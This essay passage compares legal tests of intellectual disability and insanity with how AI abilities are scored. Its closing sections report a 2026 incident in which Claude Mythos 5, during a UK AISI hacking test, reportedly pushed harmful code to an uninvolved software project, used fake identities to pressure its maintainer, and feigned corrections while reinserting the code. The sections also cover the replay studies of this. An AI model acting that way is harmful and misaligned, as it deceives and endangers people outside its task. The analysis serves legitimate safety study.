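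Strengths can still be evidence that a supposed deficit isn't real. If Moore had kept accurate accounts for a lawn-mowing business, that would be a good reason to doubt a test showing that he couldn't handle money. Mowing the lawns is a much weaker reason, since a person can do it without understanding what he earns. The majority criticised "the arbitrary offsetting of deficits against unconnected strengths", which does not rule out considering strengths that are connected to the deficit.

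The Texas court reconsidered the case on the existing trial record and reached the same result. According to the Supreme Court's 2019 decision, as published by FindLaw, the Texas court emphasised that Moore had filed papers in court without a lawyer, done sums when shopping in prison and shown leadership by refusing to mop up spilled oatmeal. The Supreme Court said the papers were relevant but would be convincing only if Moore had written them himself, which the Texas court had declined to decide. This time the justices themselves concluded that Moore was disabled, as the prosecutor had already accepted.

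### The dissenters' case

Chief Justice Roberts, who dissented in 2017, complained that the majority had forbidden courts to "overemphasize" strengths without saying how much emphasis was too much. He also thought the clinical rule had at least three possible meanings:

- Strengths in one area, such as social skills, do not cancel deficits in another.
- Strengths do not outweigh deficits within the same area.
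- Evidence that someone can sometimes perform a skill does not offset evidence that he can't perform that same skill.

Roberts was right that the rule is ambiguous, and clinicians disagree about it. The first meaning is sensible, but the third would be unreasonable, because evidence that a person can do something is always relevant to whether he can do it. Moore's own test needed this kind of check because the state's expert had to give him zeros for tasks he had never had a chance to try, such as writing a cheque or using a microwave.

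A single low score can also be a testing error. If tests of three areas each wrongly report a deficit 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 14% of people without any deficit will seem to have at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>). A court should therefore check a single low score against other evidence about the same skill, not against success at an unrelated one.

Roberts voted with the majority in 2019, though ABA Journal's *For a second time, Supreme Court rules for Texas death-row inmate* reports that he still thought the earlier opinion lacked clarity. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, dissented and blamed the Texas court's error on the Supreme Court's failure to state a clear rule. That is a fair criticism of the word "overemphasize", but it hardly excuses the Texas court for treating a refusal to mop up oatmeal as leadership.

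### Smith's reading score

The argument came up again in 2026 in the case of Joseph Smith, the Alabama prisoner with five IQ scores in the 70s. In his dissent, Justice Thomas stressed that Smith could read at an 11th-grade level, which is normal for an American pupil of 16 or 17. Smith's expert admitted that this was "not consistent" with intellectual disability, and Alabama's expert called it "totally inconsistent". Alabama had relied on the reading score in its appeal, according to Law360's *High Court Mulls IQ Standards In Death Penalty Cases*.

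This argument is much better than the one about lawns, because understanding a text takes vocabulary, memory and reasoning. But the score conflicted with others. Smith had read at a fourth-grade level around the time of his trial. Later tests placed him at the first percentile for naming pictures and the third for understanding spoken words, according to the decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama. Alabama's expert had also read a questionnaire aloud to Smith because he was concerned about Smith's ability to read it. These differences needed an explanation before anyone treated the best result as decisive.

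Even a correct reading score would not have changed the finding about daily life. The judge required deficits in at least two of ten skill areas and found four: social skills, self-direction, independent living at home, and functional academics. "Functional academics" means using school skills in daily life, so someone with a high grade level can still have a deficit in it. Without that area, Smith would still have had deficits in three. The score mattered more to whether his intellectual functioning was low enough, which the judge already considered a close question.

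A clearly normal IQ would have defeated Smith's claim, since poor adaptive functioning is not enough on its own. But a normal IQ would not have made him better at living alone, much as EVR, the accountant with frontal lobe damage, could not do his job despite his high IQ.

### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

The dispute over Moore's strengths was partly about how to combine several results. Under a *compensatory* rule, high marks make up for low ones, as when a university averages a student's grades. Under a *conjunctive* rule, a candidate must reach a minimum on every part, so a learner driver with full marks in the written test still fails if she can't stop at a red light.

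In an IQ score, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. On the test that gave Smith 74 overall, he scored 86 for perceptual reasoning and lower for verbal ability. The clinical rule for adaptive functioning allows less of this offsetting, since a person counts as coping adequately only if none of the three areas is seriously deficient.

The table compares the two rules for a system tested on ten abilities. It also includes the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

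| Scores on the ten abilities | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| Nine at 100%, one at zero | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of ability scores hardly distinguishes a system with no serious weakness from one that completely lacks an ability. The geometric mean does, but it is far too sensitive to scores near zero. If a system scored 100% on nine abilities and 0% on a tenth, one lucky answer in a hundred on the tenth would raise its geometric mean from 0% to 63%.

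Conjunctive rules also reject some capable candidates. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, she has only a 60% chance of passing them all. An examiner who sets ten minimums therefore needs accurate tests or has to allow retakes.

### Hard theorems and easy questions

AI models in 2026 had very uneven profiles. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) starts with recent achievements in mathematics. One is a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original hypothesis since 1859. Another is computer-checked progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. These are clear strengths,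 and models did not get them by memorising the answers, because nobody had the answers.

The Google researchers then gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

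Most of that fall is what we would expect from chance. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time. The five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so their failures look more like lapses than missing abilities. Cheaper models were much less consistent. The worst of 12 in one comparison was reliable on only 18.6% of families, although it got at least one answer right in more than 98%.

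The exam's designers looked for easy questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving a model more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. A firm that uses a model only to read contracts can largely ignore those errors.

Failures like these surprise people because a person who can do something hard can usually do easier things of the same kind. The order of difficulty can be quite different for models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) gave models 18 Vietnamese school exams. Candidates averaged 4.78 out of 10 on the 2025 mathematics exam, their worst result, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. Across all the exams, the correlation between that model's marks and the candidates' was 0.04, though with so few exams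 the true figure could be moderate.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a similar difference within topics. On the six topics that were hardest for models, they scored little better than guessing, even on beginners' questions, while the scores of five French speakers fell gradually from beginners' questions to experts' questions. So a model's success on an expert question about one topic may be a poor reason to trust it with a beginner's question about another.

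People make mistakes on easy questions too. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning problems and trick questions. The benchmark's site has since crossed out its claim that people beat every model, so a model's seemingly basic weakness may not last long.

Small error rates matter most in long tasks. If a job has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will complete the whole job without an error

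0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 54%

of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the model catches and repairs two-thirds of its errors, its success rate rises to about 82%. Brilliance at one step does nothing for the others, so a long job works like a conjunctive test.

### Ten abilities in one score

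*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a compensatory score, in which strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and strength of its mental abilities. To measure this, it takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Each ability contributes up to 10% of an "AGI Score", and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

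At 100%, the choice of rule makes no difference, because a system can get full marks overall only by getting full marks on every ability. The definition of AGI therefore requires all of the abilities. A lower score can describe very different systems. One at 90% might be slightly weak at everything, or it might be excellent at nine things and unable to remember anything new. The second system could be far from replacing a well-educated adult in most jobs, even though its score makes it look close.

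*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging for this reason. It treats general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency", meaning that a system has to be adequate across all the important areas. It compares results from a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

score = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest score. Reporting the mean at several values of *p* shows how much a system's apparent generality depends on letting strengths offset weaknesses.

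The objection is sound, but the comparison with humans doesn't support a strict minimum. IQ tests let strengths compensate for weaknesses, and nobody denies that a blind person has general intelligence, even though she would score zero on a visual test. Perhaps a general intelligence needs to be able to reason and learn but can lack one of the senses. If so, the ten abilities should not all have the same minimum, and whoever sets the minimums has to justify the differences.

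*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, counts the fixed list of ten areas as an advantage because a developer can't pass by choosing the ones where its system excels. But while the list comes from research on people, the weights and the adaptation of the tests were chosen later for AI. The review also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. That matters for a model that knows a tax rule but mentions the deadline only if asked.

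### Which rule fits which use

When a model is used to make discoveries, its best result can matter more than its average or its worst. A mathematician who wants a proof can have the model make a thousand attempts and keep one that a proof-checking program accepts. She still has to make sure that the program checked the right statement, but the failed attempts only use time and computing power, and the model's failures at unrelated basic tasks don't matter for this purpose. This argument is much weaker in fields where checking an answer takes as long as finding it.

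For unsupervised work, it is usually right to use a conjunctive rule, which requires a system to meet a minimum standard in each ability the job needs, but not in others. For example, a model that orders a shop's stock from photographs of its shelves has to read the photographs, predict sales and do the sums. If it miscounts the tins, the order will probably be wrong even if the sums are right. But if an employee counts the tins, the model no longer needs to read photographs well, because the minimum applies to the model and its helpers together.

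Averaging scores across tasks is reasonable when the tasks are separate and no single failure does much harm. A library choosing an assistant to answer unrelated questions might accept weak answers about sport in return for better ones about history. It should still set a minimum standard for medical questions, because good answers about history don't help a reader who has received dangerous advice about her medication.

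A developer assessing how dangerous a model is should not let its weaknesses offset a dangerous strength. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is no safer because it miscounts the mugs in a picture. A missing ability can make a model less dangerous, but only if an attack requires that ability and the attacker can't supply it. A criminal can look at a picture himself, but he may be unable to find an unknown flaw in a browser. For each kind of attack, the developer therefore has to work out which steps the model can't do and whether a likely attacker could do them without it.

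## Whether skilled conduct shows responsibility

To judge whether a prisoner was intellectually disabled, Texas used seven questions, including whether his crime took planning. Planning also comes up when a defendant pleads insanity, because jurors find it hard to believe that someone who bought a gun, chose a place and waited there was insane.

In January 1843, Daniel M'Naghten shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the British prime minister, Robert Peel, in London, apparently mistaking him for Peel. M'Naghten had run a woodturning business in Glasgow, and the prosecution argued that a man who managed his affairs so well was responsible for his crime. Doctors testified that he had delusions that Peel's party, the Tories, was persecuting him, and the jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the senior judges to state the law, and their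 answer became the M'Naghten rule.

### Knowing what the act is and that it is wrong

The rule presumes that everyone is sane. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that, when he acted, a disease of the mind had so damaged his reason that he did not know "the nature and quality of the act" or did not know that it was wrong. Lawyers call these two conditions the limbs of the rule.

Justice Breyer illustrated the difference in his dissent in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020). One man kills a person he has mistaken for a dog, so he does not understand what he is doing. Another knows he is killing a person but thinks a dog has ordered him to, so he may not understand that it is wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed Kansas to stop treating the second kind of failure as a complete defence, so only the first man would be sure of an acquittal there.

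Neither limb of the insanity defence covers someone who knows that his act is wrong but can't stop himself. In *R v Keal* (2022), a man had attacked three relatives during a psychotic illness. The English Court of Appeal held that the defence does not extend to a defendant who knew that he was doing wrong but believed he had no choice.

Some American states also excuse a defendant who lacks "substantial capacity" to make his conduct conform to the law. This test comes from the Model Penal Code, a set of draft laws from 1962 that many states adopted in part. Congress removed this kind of test from federal law in 1984, after a jury acquitted John Hinckley of trying to kill President Reagan.

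Tests of control are hard to apply because an impulse nobody could have resisted looks much like one the defendant chose not to resist. The American Psychiatric Association described the line between them as "no sharper than that between twilight and dusk". One rough check is to ask whether the defendant would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. If not, he could respond to at least one reason to stop.

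### Clark's plan and Clark's delusion

Early one morning in June 2000, 17-year-old Eric Clark drove a pickup truck around a residential block in Flagstaff, Arizona, playing loud music. Officer Jeffrey Moritz, who was in uniform and driving a marked car, pulled him over. Less than a minute later, Clark shot and killed him. Witnesses said that Clark had told them a few weeks earlier that he wanted to shoot police officers, and the prosecution argued that he had used the music to lure an officer.

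Nobody disputed that Clark had paranoid schizophrenia. He thought that aliens had taken over Flagstaff, that some of them impersonated officials, and that only bullets would stop them. At home he had rigged fishing line with beads and wind chimes to warn him of intruders, and he kept a bird in his car to detect poisoned air.

Most of the evidence of planning fits either account of what was in his mind:

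| What Clark did | If he wanted to kill a police officer | If he thought the police were aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Talked about shooting police | He hated the police | He thought they were a threat to his life |
| Circled the block with loud music | He was luring an officer | He was luring an alien in uniform |
| Ran away and hid the gun | He feared arrest | He feared the other aliens |
| Set up alarms at home | No obvious reason | He was protecting himself |

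The alarms are good evidence that Clark had the delusion, but they don't establish that it controlled what he did that morning, because he could have believed in aliens and still known that the officer he shot was human.

Planning does count against some claims. The defence psychiatrist testified that Clark was incapable of luring Officer Moritz, and a successful lure would refute that. Planning might also be rarer among severely deluded people. Suppose a juror starts with even odds on whether Clark believed Moritz was an alien, and thinks a man with that delusion would be half as likely to set such a trap as a man without it. Evidence of the plan should then lower the juror's probability of delusion from a half to a third, which still leaves plenty of doubt.

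Under Arizona law, Clark had to prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence, so the doubt counted against him. The state's psychiatrist thought the luring, the escape and the hidden gun showed that Clark knew he was doing wrong. The judge found that Clark's illness had not distorted his sense of reality badly enough to excuse him, and sentenced him to life without possibility of release for 25 years.

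In *Clark v. Arizona* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Clark's conviction. Arizona had reduced the M'Naghten rule to its second part, and Justice Souter saw little harm in this because a man who doesn't know what he is doing can't know that it is wrong. The harder issue was a state rule about expert evidence. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Clark intended or knew that he was killing a police officer, but the judge could use the psychiatrists' opinions about his illness only when deciding whether he was insane, not when deciding what he knew. Souter accepted the restriction because such opinions are contested and can mislead jurors, and noted that witnesses could still describe Clark's odd behaviour.

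Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that Clark could not have known he was killing an officer if he thought Moritz was an alien. He seems right. The psychiatric evidence explained how Clark could have planned the killing without knowing whom he was killing. Without it, the planning looked like far stronger evidence of that knowledge than it was.

Skill is the ability to choose means that achieve one's ends, and Clark's conduct is strong evidence that he had it. Responsibility also requires understanding what one is doing and, under the wider tests, some ability to be guided by the reasons against doing it. A person can lose either of these and still be just as skilled at setting a trap.

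### How examiners form an opinion

An insanity defence, unlike competence to stand trial, concerns the defendant's state of mind at one moment in the past. Clark was found incompetent in 2001 and competent two years later, after treatment, but neither finding establishes his state of mind on the morning of the shooting. Examiners have to reconstruct it from medical records, witnesses and the defendant's own account, which he may have reason to distort.

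The psychologist Richard Rogers published the Rogers Criminal Responsibility Assessment Scales in 1984 to structure this judgement. The examiner rates the reliability of the defendant's account, signs of brain damage, symptoms of mental illness, understanding of the act, and control over behaviour. Planning and awareness of criminality are separate items, so an examiner can rate a defendant high on planning and low on awareness. The examiner then answers a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to an opinion under the relevant legal test.

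In Rogers's research, pairs of examiners using the scales agreed on the final opinion well over 90% of the time. Critics reply that the numbers make personal judgements look like measurements. Agreement also doesn't show that the examiners are right, since both may be too impressed by a careful plan.

Ordinary practice is less consistent. Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini (2013), in *How Reliable Are Forensic Evaluations of Legal Sanity?*, studied 165 defendants in Hawaii, where three examiners separately assess each case. All three agreed in about 55% of cases. If each opinion was simply "sane" or "insane", one pair out of three still agreed in the remaining 45%, so any two examiners agreed about

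0.55 + 0.45 / 3 = 70%

of the time. That is not much better than chance. If examiners picked a third of defendants at random and called them insane, two of them would agree 56% of the time. Hawaii's examiners did better on competence to stand trial, where an earlier study by the same team found that all three agreed in 71% of first assessments. They could at least observe the state of mind they were judging.

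### The test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had similar trouble reconstructing an incident in 2026. It had asked models to break into a simulated computer network, and some of them took action against people outside the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in its first account that August, the institute was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

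Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. In the worst run, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and then submitted harmful code to a software project whose developers were not involved in the test. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but he refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

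The model's conduct was organised. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to add the harmful code again. If a human defendant had done this, a lawyer would present it as proof of a guilty mind, like Clark's hidden gun. But deceiving the target is normal in a hacking exercise, so the cover-up would also make sense if the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

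Unlike a court, the institute could rerun the same moment. In long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the target.

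After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still kept attacking in every replay. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results of Anthropic's own replays from other points in the run.

| Tester | Point in the run | What the testers changed | Replays with an attack |
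|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 statements that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | 25 of 25 |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic | Early | Nothing | 83% |
| Anthropic | Early | The model's reasoning now mentioned possible harm to real people | 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | Nothing | 98% |
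| Anthropic | Middle or late | The record now showed that the developers were real | 95% |

Information about real people made a large difference early in the run and almost none later. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum. Alternatively, where the change was made may have mattered more than when, since the early edit altered the model's own reasoning and the late ones mostly supplied facts. Inserting the same sentence in the same place, such as the model's reasoning, at several points in the run would separate these explanations.

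### Knowledge without control

One might describe Mythos 5 as knowing that it was doing wrong and being unable to stop, because it gave the right answer when asked but attacked when the circumstances were otherwise the same. Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between answers and conduct in six of the seven models they compared, though for three of the six the gap was slight or unclear when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

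The word "knowledge" is questionable because the answers came from separate runs in which someone had raised the subject. The model may not have considered the harm while it worked, even if it could recognise it, much as some patients with brain injuries can state a sensible plan but don't think of it when they need it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

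When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, it often decided that he was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this evidence of "motivated reasoning". If Mythos 5 did believe its conclusion, its case is closer to the first limb of M'Naghten, a failure to grasp what the act was. But under the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who suspects that a parcel contains drugs and avoids opening it may be treated as knowing what is inside.

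"Without control" is also too strong, because an explicit instruction not to attack stopped the model in 22 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate of attack despite the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Practical obstacles stopped it too. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, the main reason in its reasoning was that the attack would be difficult. For several other models, the reasons were mostly harm or the limits of the task.

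Philosophers disagree about what this sort of selective response shows. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that if someone would act on one good reason to stop, he can act on others. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man so afraid of open spaces that he won't leave home even for his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if the house caught fire. So he can walk out of the door, but it seems wrong to conclude that he could have gone to the wedding. Likewise, Mythos 5 may be able to obey a prohibition but unable, late in a task, to act on the fact that someone will get hurt.

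Probably the model could state the reason against the attack and could stop, but the reason had little influence on whether it stopped. This is a serious defect in anything that works unsupervised, whether or not it counts as a lack of control. A tester who only asked the model questions would have missed it.

Newer models did much better, but it is unclear why. In Anthropic's replays they began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of the larger set of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it far more often, so they may have believed they were being watched throughout. The evidence for all the models also depends heavily on their written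 reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

### Who is liable

The Record notes that incidents like this one have raised questions about liability. Current law does not make a model liable, however well it understands its conduct, because a model is not a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a bereaved passenger wrong information about fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

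Criminal law fits such cases badly. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main hacking offences apply only to a person who knows that the access or other act is unauthorised. A criminal who tells a model to attack a company knows this, but a tester whose model unexpectedly attacks a stranger probably doesn't. The model's "knowledge" can't substitute for the tester's.

Civil claims are more promising because negligence doesn't require intent. A victim has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused damage of a foreseeable kind. He can bring the claim against the developer, the organisation running the model, or both. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

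The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive mainly compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company would usually need another basis for its claim if a model disrupted its systems.

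Nobody has much to claim compensation for in the British incident, because the maintainer rejected the code. If the code had spread, the institute would have looked more exposed to claims than Anthropic, because it had connected the model to the internet, run it without the usual safeguards and given it faulty instructions. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If a customer using those safeguards had suffered the same attack, more of the blame would probably have fallen on the developer. In July 2026 either organisation might have argued that nobody could have foreseen a model inventing people to vouch for its code. Anyone who runs Mythos 5 in the same way after the October reports will find that much harder to argue.
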